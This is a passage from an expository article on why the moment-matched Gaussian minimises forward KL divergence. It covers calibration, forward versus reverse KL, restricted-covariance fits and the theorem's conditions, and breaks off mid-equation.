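# Moment matching as the best Gaussian approximation in KL divergence, and what it means for predictive uncertainty in learned models

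## What is a Gaussian approximation, and how is its quality measured?

A Gaussian approximation replaces a probability distribution with a Gaussian (or normal) distribution, the bell-shaped distribution that is fully specified by its mean and variance. Statisticians and engineers have long used Gaussian approximations, usually because the original distribution is hard to store or calculate with, and many neural networks use them to attach error bars to predictions. The replacement loses information. For example, a lopsided distribution and a two-humped one can have the same mean and variance, in which case matching those two values gives the same Gaussian for both.

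The usual Gaussian approximation has the same mean and covariance as the original distribution and is called the moment-matched Gaussian. The argument for using it depends on measuring error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. People who use the error bars tend to care instead about whether outcomes fall inside them as often as they should. The two standards are related, but a forecast can do well on one and badly on the other.

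### Densities, means and covariances

A continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, has zero probability of taking any one exact value, so we assign probabilities to intervals. We do this with a density, a non-negative function $p(x)$ whose area over an interval is the probability that the quantity falls in that interval. The total area is one. The height of the curve is not a probability and can exceed one. For example, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 peaks at about 4.

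The mean $\mu$ is the average value. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation $\sigma$, has the same units as the quantity itself. In one dimension the Gaussian density is

$$N(x;\mu,\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Every Gaussian puts about 68% of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean and 90% within 1.645. Other distributions need not.

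With several quantities at once, $x$ becomes a vector of $d$ numbers, and one also has to record how they move together. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive when they tend to be high on the same occasions. A $d\times d$ matrix $\Sigma$ holds the covariances, with the variances on its diagonal, and the density becomes

$$N(x;\mu,\Sigma)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d\det\Sigma}}\exp\left(-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right).$$

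The exponent is still a squared distance from the mean, now in units of the spread in each direction. The formula requires $\Sigma$ to be positive definite, which means the distribution has some spread in every direction. The logarithm of this density is a quadratic function of $x$, and most of the special properties of Gaussian approximation come from that.

### Predictive distributions

An ordinary regression model takes an input $x$ and returns one number. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) contrasts this point-wise output with a distribution output, where the model returns a probability distribution $p(y|x)$ for the unknown $y$, called the predictive distribution. A single number can be a poor summary of this distribution. In a toy example from *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), the outcomes at a given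 input cluster around separate values, so the mean lies far from nearly every observation and a symmetric interval around it covers mostly empty space.

Many models nevertheless report only a mean and a variance, in effect predicting a Gaussian distribution. In *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels* (2026), for instance, a neural network returns a Gaussian for each cloud property, and the researchers have to check whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable.

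Gaussian approximations are common partly because they take little storage. A Gaussian over ten outputs needs 10 means and 55 distinct variances and covariances, whereas a grid with twenty cells along each axis would need about ten trillion entries. Common error measures also have exact formulas for Gaussians, so they need no simulation. A user who wants a 90% interval for one output can take $\mu\pm1.645\,\sigma$, but this is safe only if the outcomes are close to Gaussian.

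### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If a model makes 1,000 predictions with 90% intervals, about 900 intervals should contain the outcome. Calibration is the broader requirement that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In regression, it usually means that intervals at every level contain the stated share of outcomes.

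Calibration alone is a weak test, because a vague forecast can pass it. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distribution is, measured for example by the width of its intervals. It depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that forecasters should aim for the sharpest distributions that remain calibrated.

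Statisticians use the probability integral transform (PIT) to check all interval levels together. The PIT value of a forecast is the probability it assigned to values no larger than the outcome. Suppose the forecast for a temperature is Gaussian with mean 20 and standard deviation 2. An outcome of 22 has a PIT value of 0.84, and an outcome of 17 has a PIT value of 0.07. When forecasts are calibrated and continuous, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is because a PIT value below 0.3, for example, occurs exactly when the outcome falls below the forecast's 30% quantile, which happens 30% of the time if the forecast is calibrated.

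A histogram of PIT values should therefore be flat, and when it isn't, its shape helps diagnose what is wrong with the forecast. Gneiting and colleagues interpret a U shape as a sign that the predictive distributions are often too narrow, a hump as a sign that they are too wide, and a triangle as a sign that they are biased.

A flat histogram does not guarantee that the forecasts are correct. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting. In each round they drew a state $\mu$ (say, of the atmosphere) from $N(0,1)$, then drew the outcome from $N(\mu,1)$. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues $N(\mu,1)$. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues $N(0,2)$, the correct distribution of outcomes over all rounds. A third forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, always issues a wrong distribution, picked at random from $N(\mu+0.5,1)$, $N(\mu-0.5,1)$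 and $N(\mu,1.69)$.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

The three have nearly the same coverage, and their PIT histograms all look flat. They differ in width and in log loss, a penalty defined in the next part of this section.

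The climatological forecaster's errors cancel across rounds. Its 90% interval always runs from about −2.33 to 2.33, which contains the outcome 98% of the time when the state is 0 but 63% of the time when the state is 2. The stated 90% is right on average over all days, but it would be badly wrong for somebody who needed the forecast only on days when the state is 2.

Calibration on average over inputs is weaker than calibration at each input. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) describes a range of conditions between the two. A uniform PIT, also called probabilistic calibration, guarantees nominal coverage for intervals bounded by quantiles, but only on average. Auto-calibration is a much stronger condition, which requires that the outcomes follow a given distribution across all the cases where the model issued it. A climatological forecaster, which always issues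 the same distribution, is still auto-calibrated if that distribution is correct for all cases pooled. Ruling it out requires a condition that also takes the input into account.

Calibration at each input is hard to require in practice. When the input is continuous, a data set rarely contains the same input twice, so there is no frequency to compare with the stated probability. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, point out that no method can learn the true conditional distribution from finite data without strong extra assumptions, so they test calibration averaged over inputs. They trained networks on 57 tabular data sets and found that a significant number of the networks were miscalibrated even by that weaker standard.

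### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The log loss of a forecast on a single outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability, or density, that the forecast gave that outcome. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this quantity *surprise*. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. In the simulation above, the ideal forecaster had a log loss of 1.41 nats per round and the climatological forecaster 1.75, so ignoring the state added about a third of a nat per round.

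KL divergence is this kind of cost, averaged exactly. It is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with $q$ when the outcomes come from $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

For discrete outcomes, a sum replaces the integral. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution, so no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. In the simulation, the divergence between the ideal and the climatological forecast, averaged over the states, is $\tfrac12\log 2\approx0.35$, close to the observed gap of 0.34.

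KL divergence is the cross-entropy of $p$ and $q$ minus the entropy of $p$. The cross-entropy is the average log loss of the forecast $q$ when outcomes come from $p$. The entropy is the average log loss of forecasting $p$ itself, the loss that remains even for a perfect forecaster.

For a distribution with a density, the second part has the name differential entropy:

$$h(p)=-\int p(x)\log p(x)\,dx .$$

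Differential entropy grows as the distribution spreads out. For a Gaussian it equals $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, or about $1.42+\log\sigma$. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative, as for a uniform distribution on an interval of length one half, and it depends on the units. Changing from metres to centimetres adds $\log 100\approx4.6$. Cross-entropy shifts by the same amount, so KL divergence, which is cross-entropy minus entropy, does not change.

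KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a distance. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain every morning. The log loss is 0.105 on dry days and 2.303 on wet ones, which averages 1.204. Always announcing 50% would give the lowest possible average, 0.693, and the divergence is the difference, 0.511. If we exchange the two distributions, so that it rains on 10% of days and the forecaster always announces 50%, the average loss is 0.693, the lowest possible is 0.325, and the divergence is 0.368.

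The gap becomes extreme as a forecast approaches certainty. The divergence is infinite for a 0% forecast of rain in a place where it rains half the time, but 0.693 for a 50% forecast in a place where it never rains.

*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) uses the common names for the two orders of KL divergence between a target $p$ and an approximation $q$. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, takes the average under $p$, and the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, takes it under $q$. The entropy of $p$ does not depend on $q$, so minimising the forward divergence over $q$ is the same as minimising cross-entropy, i.e. the average log loss. Much approximate Bayesian inference uses the reverse divergence because averages under the target usually cannot be computed directly, while averages under a simple $q$ are easy to compute.

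For two Gaussians both orders have an exact value, and *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026) gives the formula for any dimension. In one dimension it reads

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)\,\|\,N(\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)\big)=\log\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}-\frac12 .$$

For Gaussians with equal means, the forward KL divergence is larger when the forecast is too narrow by a factor of two than when it is too wide by the same factor. If the true standard deviation is 2 and the forecast's is 1, the divergence is 0.81. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the forecast's is 2, it is 0.32.

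The choice of order matters most when the target has several humps. Let $p$ be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3, and let $q$ be the Gaussian centred at 3. The reverse divergence is about 0.69, since $q$ puts nearly all its probability where $p$ also has high density. The forward divergence is above 8, because half of the outcomes drawn from $p$ land where $q$ has almost no density. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) calls the reverse order "mode-seeking" and the forward order "mean-seeking".

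The forward order also has a drawback. The moment-matched Gaussian for this mixture has mean 0 and variance 10, so it peaks in the gap between the humps, where its density is about 28 times that of $p$. *Variational objectives and KL Divergence*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture notes, describes the same problem: when $p$ is the distribution of a model's plausible parameters, the matched Gaussian can be centred on implausible ones. The matched Gaussian is still the best one by forward KL. For any $p$ with a finite mean and a positive-definite covariance matrix, the Gaussian $q$ with the same mean and covariance as $p$ makes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ smallest among all Gaussians.

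## Why does the closest Gaussian have the same mean and covariance?

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function of $x$, so its average depends only on the mean and covariance of $x$. A Gaussian forecast therefore has the same average log loss under any two distributions that share a mean and covariance. The moment-matched Gaussian $N_p$ has the same mean and covariance as $p$, so each Gaussian forecast has the same average log loss under $p$ as under $N_p$. The best forecast for outcomes drawn from $N_p$ is $N_p$ itself, so $N_p$ is also the best Gaussian forecast for $p$.

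Writing the argument out in full also gives the exact cost of a wrong mean or covariance.

### Expanding the divergence

Let $p$ have a finite mean $\mu$, a positive-definite covariance $\Sigma$ and a finite differential entropy $h(p)$, and let $q=N(m,S)$ be any Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-h(p)-\mathbb{E}_p[\log q(x)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average under $p$. The Gaussian density gives

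$$-\log q(x)=\tfrac12\left[d\log 2\pi+\log\det S+(x-m)^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}(x-m)\right].$$

Only the last term depends on $x$. To average it, write $x-m$ as $(x-\mu)+(\mu-m)$ and multiply out. The cross terms average to zero, because $x-\mu$ does. The piece $(\mu-m)^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}(\mu-m)$ is a constant. The remaining piece, $(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}(x-\mu)$, averages to $\mathrm{tr}(S^{-1}\Sigma)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension this is just the true variance divided by the stated variance. Altogether,

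$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,N(m,S))=-h(p)+\tfrac12\left[d\log 2\pi+\log\det S+\mathrm{tr}(S^{-1}\Sigma)+(\mu-m)^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}(\mu-m)\right].$$

The right-hand side depends on $p$ only through its entropy, mean and covariance, and the entropy does not depend on $q$. A long tail or a second peak in $p$ can therefore change the divergence, but it affects which Gaussian is best only through the mean and covariance.

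The last term is a squared distance between $\mu$ and $m$, so for every choice of $S$ it is smallest, at zero, when $m=\mu$. Choosing the covariance involves a trade-off. In one dimension, with stated variance $s^2$ and true variance $\sigma^2$, the relevant terms are $\log s^2+\sigma^2/s^2$. The logarithm grows as the forecast widens, and the ratio grows as it narrows. The derivative with respect to $s^2$ is $1/s^2-\sigma^2/s^4$, which is zero only at $s^2=\sigma^2$, so the minimum is there.

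### Splitting the divergence in two

Setting $m=\mu$ and $S=\Sigma$ in the expansion makes the trace equal to $d$ and the last term zero, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,N_p)=\tfrac12\log\left((2\pi e)^d\det\Sigma\right)-h(p)=h(N_p)-h(p).$$

This quantity, the negentropy of $p$, is the loss that remains after choosing the best Gaussian. Subtracting it from the general expansion removes $h(p)$ and leaves

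$$\tfrac12\left[\log\frac{\det S}{\det\Sigma}+\mathrm{tr}(S^{-1}\Sigma)-d+(\mu-m)^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}(\mu-m)\right],$$

which is exactly the KL divergence from one Gaussian, $N(\mu,\Sigma)$, to another, $N(m,S)$. Hence, for every Gaussian $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,N_p)+\mathrm{KL}(N_p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term on the right is the divergence that remains whichever Gaussian we use, and the second is the extra divergence from choosing a Gaussian other than $N_p$. The second term is never negative and is zero only when $q=N_p$, so the moment-matched Gaussian is the closest and no other Gaussian ties with it.

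We can check the sign of the second term without using the general fact that KL divergence is non-negative. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of $S^{-1}\Sigma$, which are all positive. In one dimension, the single $\lambda$ is the true variance divided by the stated variance. With the means equal, the second term is $\tfrac12\sum_i(\lambda_i-1-\log\lambda_i)$. The function $\lambda-1-\log\lambda$ is zero at $\lambda=1$ and positive everywhere else, so any mismatch in covariance adds to the divergence.

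The identity resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths and a right angle at $N_p$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives a version for a much wider class of distributions, using only algebra and the non-negativity of KL divergence. There, the divergence from $p$ to any member of the class equals the divergence from $p$ to a reference member, plus the divergence between the two members, plus a correction proportional to the mismatch in moments between $p$ and the reference member. The correction vanishes when the moments match.

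For example, waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 have density $e^{-x}$ for $x\ge0$, variance 1 and differential entropy exactly 1 nat. Their negentropy is therefore $1.42-1=0.42$ nats. The table splits the divergence from this distribution to several Gaussians into its two parts.

| Gaussian | Cost of being Gaussian | Cost of the wrong Gaussian | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
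| $N(1,1)$, moment-matched | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| $N(1,4)$, standard deviation doubled | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| $N(1,0.25)$, standard deviation halved | 0.42 | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| $N(0,1)$, mean too low by 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

As in the previous section, the KL divergence increases more when the standard deviation is halved than when it is doubled. The middle column would be the same for any other distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. For a uniform distribution with those moments, only the first column changes, to 0.18.

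### A proof that covers other families

A different proof shows that matching moments is not special to Gaussians. An exponential family is a set of distributions whose densities have the form

$$q_\theta(x)=b(x)\exp\left(\theta\cdot T(x)-A(\theta)\right).$$

Here $T(x)$ is a fixed list of functions of $x$, called the sufficient statistics, and $\theta$ is a list of adjustable numbers, the natural parameters. The factor $b(x)$ is fixed, and the log-partition function $A(\theta)$ is the logarithm of whatever constant makes the total probability one. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, $b(x)=1$ and

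$$T(x)=(x,\;x^2),\qquad \theta=\left(\frac{m}{s^2},\;-\frac{1}{2s^2}\right),\qquad A(\theta)=-\frac{\theta_1^2}{4\theta_2}+\frac12\log\frac{\pi}{-\theta_2}.$$

Since $\log q_\theta$ is linear in $T$ apart from $A$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)=A(\theta)-\theta\cdot\mathbb{E}_p[T(x)]+\text{terms without }\theta.$$

The gradient of $A$ is the average of $T$ under $q_\theta$. One sees this by differentiating the logarithm of the normalising integral, which brings down a factor $T(x)$ and divides by the integral. For the Gaussian, the two derivatives of the formula above work out to $m$ and $m^2+s^2$, the averages of $x$ and $x^2$. The gradient of the divergence is therefore

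$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[T(x)]-\mathbb{E}_p[T(x)],$$

which is zero exactly when $q_\theta$ and $p$ agree on the average of every sufficient statistic. Two distributions that agree on the averages of $x$ and $x^2$ have the same mean and variance.

The point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum because the divergence is convex in $\theta$. The lecture notes *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* show this by calculating the matrix of second derivatives, which is the covariance matrix of $T(x)$ under $q_\theta$ and so has no negative eigenvalues. The minimum is also unique, because $ax+bx^2$ has zero variance under a Gaussian only when $a=b=0$, which makes the divergence strictly convex. The same reasoning works in several dimensions if $T(x)$ includes each product $x_ix_j$ only once.

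The choice of parameters matters for this proof because the divergence is not convex in the variance. It is concave where the Gaussian's variance is more than twice the true variance. Schneider and Helin (2026), in *Optimal approximation error approach in Bayesian inverse problems*, avoid this problem by using the inverse covariance matrix $G=S^{-1}$ instead. The divergence then contains $-\tfrac12\log\det G+\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(G\Sigma)$, which is strictly convex in $G$ and has its minimum at $G=\Sigma^{-1}$.

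Herbrich, in *Minimising the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, states the general rule that the closest member of an exponential family is the one that matches the expected values of the family's statistics. For Poisson distributions, a standard model for counts, the only statistic is the count itself. If a set of counts has mean 4 and variance 12, the closest Poisson distribution has mean 4 and also variance 4, because a Poisson variance always equals the mean. Gaussians match two moments because their log density contains both $x$ and $x^2$.

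The rule assumes that the family has a matching member, as Dymetman points out. The Gaussian family always does, because any finite mean and positive-definite covariance matrix define a Gaussian.

### The link to maximum entropy

The moment-matched Gaussian also has the largest differential entropy of any distribution with the same mean and covariance. Since KL divergence is never negative, the formula $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,N_p)=h(N_p)-h(p)$ implies that $h(p)$ cannot exceed $h(N_p)$. The University of British Columbia's *Stat 521A Lecture 6* slides prove this the same way, again using the fact that $\log N_p$ is quadratic and so has the same average under $p$ and $N_p$. For example, the exponential distribution with rate 1 has an entropy of 1 nat, while the Gaussian with the same mean and variance has an entropy of 1.42 nats.

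The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, so as not to build in assumptions. When those facts are moments, the result belongs to an exponential family. *GLASS* (2017), a paper on approximating the distribution of data summaries, connects this to KL divergence in general. The broadest distribution with the given moments is also the member of the corresponding family that minimises the KL divergence from the unknown true distribution.

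Maximum entropy is an argument for assuming a Gaussian when we know only the mean and covariance. If we know all of $p$, including that it has two peaks, we can't use the argument in that form, because replacing $p$ with $N_p$ discards known facts. The KL argument still applies, but it only compares Gaussians with one another.

### Reverse KL on a two-peaked distribution

None of these proofs works for the reverse divergence,

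$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-h(q)-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)].$$

We now average $\log p$, which is usually not quadratic, so the mean and covariance of $p$ are no longer enough to determine the closest Gaussian. The first term favours a wide $q$, while the second penalises $q$ for putting probability where $p$ has very little.

For the equal mixture of $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$ from the previous section, the Gaussian that minimizes forward KL is $N(0,10)$. Its variance is the sum of the variance within each peak, 1, and the squared distance from each peak to the overall mean, 9. The divergence from the mixture to $N(0,10)$ is 0.46 nats. By the identity, the divergence from the mixture to $N(3,1)$ is 0.46 plus the divergence from $N(0,10)$ to $N(3,1)$, which is 7.85, for a total of 8.31 nats.

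Reverse KL has to be minimised numerically, and its best Gaussian is very close to $N(3,1)$ or, equally, $N(-3,1)$. The divergence is about 0.69, close to $\log2$, because $p$ has half the density of $q$ around that peak. The best Gaussian centred at 0 has a variance of about 7.5 and a reverse divergence of 0.84.

Whether reverse KL favors a Gaussian on a single peak depends on how far apart the peaks are. If we move them to −2 and 2, the broad Gaussian has a much lower reverse KL than one centered on a single peak.

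| Peaks at | Best Gaussian centred at 0 | Gaussian on one peak | Lower reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 0.23 | 0.63 | Broad |
| −3 and 3 | 0.84 | 0.69 | One peak |

With peaks at ±2, the density midway between them is still 27% of its height at a peak, so covering the dip with a broad Gaussian adds little to the reverse KL divergence. With peaks at ±3, it is 2%. The divergence of the broad fit keeps growing as the peaks move apart, whereas that of a Gaussian fitted to one peak never exceeds about $\log 2$. The two divergences are equal when the peaks are at about ±2.8. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (Zhang, Bird and colleagues, 2019) accordingly describes one-peak fits only for well-separated peaks.

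Reverse KL can also have several best Gaussians, or several local minima where a numerical search gets stuck. *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* proves, under some assumptions on $p$, that a best Gaussian exists for reverse KL, but notes that it need not be unique. With peaks at ±3, there are two equally good minima, one near each peak, and the broad Gaussian is a third, worse local minimum. Leike and Enßlin (2016) fitted the same mixture in *Optimal Belief Approximation* and made the practical objection that a user could become very confident that the value is near 3 when a different starting point would have given −3. The 90% interval of $N(3,1)$ contains only about 45% of the outcomes.

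### Which order should one use?

Leike and Enßlin argue that forward KL is the right measure for approximating a known distribution. They reproduce an old proof based on two requirements for the loss that one incurs by reporting $q$ when the outcome turns out to be $x$:

- The loss should depend only on the probability that $q$ gave to $x$, a condition known as locality.
- Reporting the true distribution $p$ should minimise the expected loss, a condition known as properness.

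Suppose the loss is some function $L(q(x))$. The expected loss is the sum of $p(x)L(q(x))$ over all outcomes, and the probabilities $q(x)$ must add up to one. For $q=p$ to be the minimum, $p(x)L'(p(x))$ must be the same for every outcome. So $L'$ is proportional to $-1/p$, and $L$ is a negative logarithm, up to a constant and a scale. The expected loss is then the cross-entropy, which gives the same ranking of approximations as forward KL.

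Properness is hard to reject, but locality is more debatable. Suppose the temperature is 20 degrees, and two forecasts gave the same density to exactly 20. One put the rest of its probability within a few degrees of 20, and the other put much of it 30 degrees away. Locality requires the same penalty for both. Someone who cares about near misses would want a loss that distinguishes them, so for that person the proof does not single out forward KL.

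The main argument for reverse KL is still that people can compute it. Leike and Enßlin accept this as a good reason as long as the forward fit can't be computed.

Another argument is that covering everything is sometimes the wrong goal. Zhang and colleagues mention the suggestion that some image generators produce poor images because they are trained with forward KL, since a model too simple to fit all the data can put a lot of probability on images unlike any real one. They trained generators both ways on handwritten digits and got sharper samples with reverse KL. When they trained a neural network on a mixture of seven Gaussians arranged in a circle, reverse KL did not make it collapse to one peak, because the network was flexible enough to represent all seven. Forward and reverse KL therefore give different results largely because $q$ is restricted to simple distributions. If $q$ could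 be any distribution, minimizing either one would give $p$.

Leike and Enßlin similarly conclude that a single Gaussian approximates the two-peaked mixture poorly in either order of the KL divergence, and they recommend changing the set of allowed approximations.

Names for these results vary, so readers who look them up should check the formula. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) calls the forward order "inclusive" and the reverse order "exclusive". UBC calls the forward minimiser the M-projection (M for moment) and the reverse minimiser the I-projection, while Dymetman calls the forward minimiser the reverse I-projection. *Nonlinear Kalman Filtering with Divergence Minimization* (2017) swaps the usual names, so moment matching there minimises the "reverse" KL divergence.

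### When the Gaussian is not free to match everything

Many models cannot use an arbitrary mean and covariance. The identity still helps, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,N_p)$ is the same for every candidate. The best allowed Gaussian is therefore the one closest to $N_p$, and $p$ affects the choice only through its mean and covariance.

A common restriction is a diagonal covariance matrix, which treats the outputs as independent. It reduces the number of variances and covariances for ten outputs from 55 to 10. With $S$ diagonal, the expansion becomes a sum with one term per output, and each term is smallest when the mean and variance of that output are correct. So the best diagonal Gaussian keeps every individual variance and discards the correlations. The extra loss is

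$$\tfrac12\left[\sum_i\log\Sigma_{ii}-\log\det\Sigma\right],$$

which for two outputs with correlation $\rho$ is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$. This is 0.14 nats at a correlation of 0.5, 0.83 at 0.9 and 1.96 at 0.99.

Losing the correlations doesn't affect intervals for a single output, but predictions about combinations of outputs can be badly wrong. Suppose two outputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum has variance 3.8, but its variance under the diagonal Gaussian is 2. If the outputs are jointly Gaussian, a nominal 90% interval for the sum covers about 77% of outcomes. Their difference has variance 0.2, but its variance under the diagonal Gaussian is also 2, so the interval is about three times too wide.

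The diagonal Gaussian that minimizes the reverse divergence gives each output the variance it would have if the other outputs were known, which in this example is $1-0.9^2=0.19$ instead of 1. Its 90% interval for a single output covers about 53% of outcomes. The minimum divergence is 0.83 nats in both directions, so its size doesn't indicate which fit has usable error bars.

Some models go further and use a single variance for all outputs. The best choice is then the average of the individual variances. For independent outputs with variances 1 and 9, that average is 5, and using it for both raises the KL divergence by 0.51 nats compared with separate variances. The resulting intervals are too wide for the first output and too narrow for the second.

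A model may also have a mean that is wrong and that nobody can correct. Suppose the stated mean $m$ misses the true mean by $\delta=m-\mu$. In one dimension the expansion then contains $\log s^2+(\sigma^2+\delta^2)/s^2$, which is smallest at

$$s^2=\sigma^2+\delta^2.$$

When the mean is fixed, the best variance is the true variance plus the squared error of the mean. For several outputs with a full covariance matrix, this becomes $\Sigma+(\mu-m)(\mu-m)^{\mathsf T}$. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Optimal Covariance with Imperfect Mean in Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, call this conditioned moment matching and use it to correct the variances in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps.

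If a Gaussian approximation to the exponential distribution with mean 1 has to be centred at 0, its best variance is $1+1=2$, which gives a divergence of 0.77 nats. Keeping the true variance of 1 would give 0.92, as in the table above, and the moment-matched Gaussian would give 0.42. Widening the Gaussian therefore recovers only part of the loss from the wrong mean. In general, the remaining excess over the moment-matched divergence is $\tfrac12\log(1+\delta^2/\sigma^2)$.

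A model that fits its variance well around a poor mean therefore predicts a variance larger than the true noise, and we cannot tell from that variance alone how much is noise and how much is error in the mean. The best mean is the true mean for any fixed covariance, but the best covariance depends on the mean. Bao and colleagues use this fact to train the mean first and fit the variance afterwards.

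Schneider and Helin study a related restriction, in which one Gaussian has to describe the errors at all inputs. Measurements $y$ depend on an unknown quantity $x$ through a slow simulation, with added Gaussian noise of variance $\delta^2$. To save time, engineers replace the simulation with a faster one and widen the noise to allow for its errors. They usually run the fast simulation on many examples, then use the mean and covariance of the discrepancies. Schneider and Helin prove that this is the only choice that minimises forward KL, averaged over the plausible values of $x$. The resulting covariance is the noise covariance plus the covariance of the fast simulation's errors across inputs, so it is never smaller than the noise covariance.

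The engineers, however, usually want to infer $x$ from $y$, and the best approximation to the distribution of the measurements may not give the best approximation to the distribution of $x$. Schneider and Helin therefore chose the Gaussian that minimises the average forward KL divergence for $x$ itself. They show that when the fast simulation is linear and the prior for $x$ is Gaussian, the usual mean correction is still optimal, but the best covariance can differ from the moment-matched one. In tests on X-ray tomography and on fluid flow through a porous material, their method gave more accurate distributions for $x$ than the moment-matched noise did.

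## When does the result hold, and how can it fail?

The proof in the previous section assumed that $p$ has a finite mean, a positive-definite covariance and a finite differential entropy. Real data often break one of these assumptions. A data set is a finite list of points with no density, one output may be an exact function of the others, and some quantities take extreme values so often that their variance is infinite. Moment matching still gives the best Gaussian in some of these cases, but in others no best Gaussian exists.

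### The conditions

For a distribution $p$ in $d$ dimensions, $N_p$ is the unique Gaussian that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ if four conditions hold:

- $p$ has a density. If $p$ puts positive probability on a set with zero volume, such as a list of points or a line, every Gaussian gives that set zero probability and the divergence is infinite.
- The second moments are finite. Otherwise there is no covariance to match.
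- The covariance is positive definite. Otherwise $N_p$ has no density.
- The differential entropy $h(p)$ is finite. Otherwise the divergence is infinite for every Gaussian, and they all tie.

The third condition follows from the first two. If some direction had zero variance, all of the probability would lie in a hyperplane, which has zero volume, so $p$ would have no density. Finite second moments also bound the entropy above by $h(N_p)$, so the entropy is either finite or $-\infty$.

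The average of $\log p$ can be infinite only if $p$ has a very sharp spike. It is infinite for the density $p(x) = 1/(x\log^2x)$ on the interval from 0 to $1/e$, which has a mean of 0.148 and a standard deviation of 0.124 but puts about 4% of its probability within $10^{-10}$ of zero.

Published versions of the theorem differ on these conditions. *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* defines KL divergence for densities and assumes only a finite mean and a positive-definite covariance. Its proof drops the term $\mathbb{E}_p[\log p]$ because it does not depend on the Gaussian. This step is valid when the term is finite. For the spiked density, the divergence is infinite for every Gaussian, so $N_p$ is a minimiser but so are all the others, and the claimed uniqueness fails.

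Bruinsma, Requeima and colleagues (2021), in *The Gaussian Neural Process*, assume that $p$ has a density and a positive-definite covariance, and that at least one Gaussian has a finite divergence from $p$. They note that a finite entropy guarantees the last condition. That condition implies the others, though proving that it implies a finite variance takes an extra argument, given below.

The table shows what can happen in one dimension. The average log loss can be finite even when the divergence is not.

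| Distribution | Lowest KL divergence to a Gaussian | Lowest average log loss | Best Gaussian by log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.42 | 1.42 | $N(1,\,1)$ |
| The spiked density | Infinite | −0.67 | $N(0.148,\,0.0155)$ |
| Three data points: 1, 2 and 6 | Infinite | 2.19 | $N(3,\,4.67)$ |
| Always exactly 5 | Infinite | No minimum | None |
| Cauchy | Infinite | Infinite | None |

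### Why the variance must be finite

A Gaussian's log density falls with the square of the distance from its mean, so an outcome 1,000 standard deviations away has a log loss of about 500,000 nats. Even if such outcomes are rare, they can make the average loss infinite.

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality, a lower bound on KL divergence, turns this into a proof. For any function $\varphi$ for which the right-hand side makes sense,

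$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_p[\varphi(x)]-\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{\varphi(x)}\big].$$

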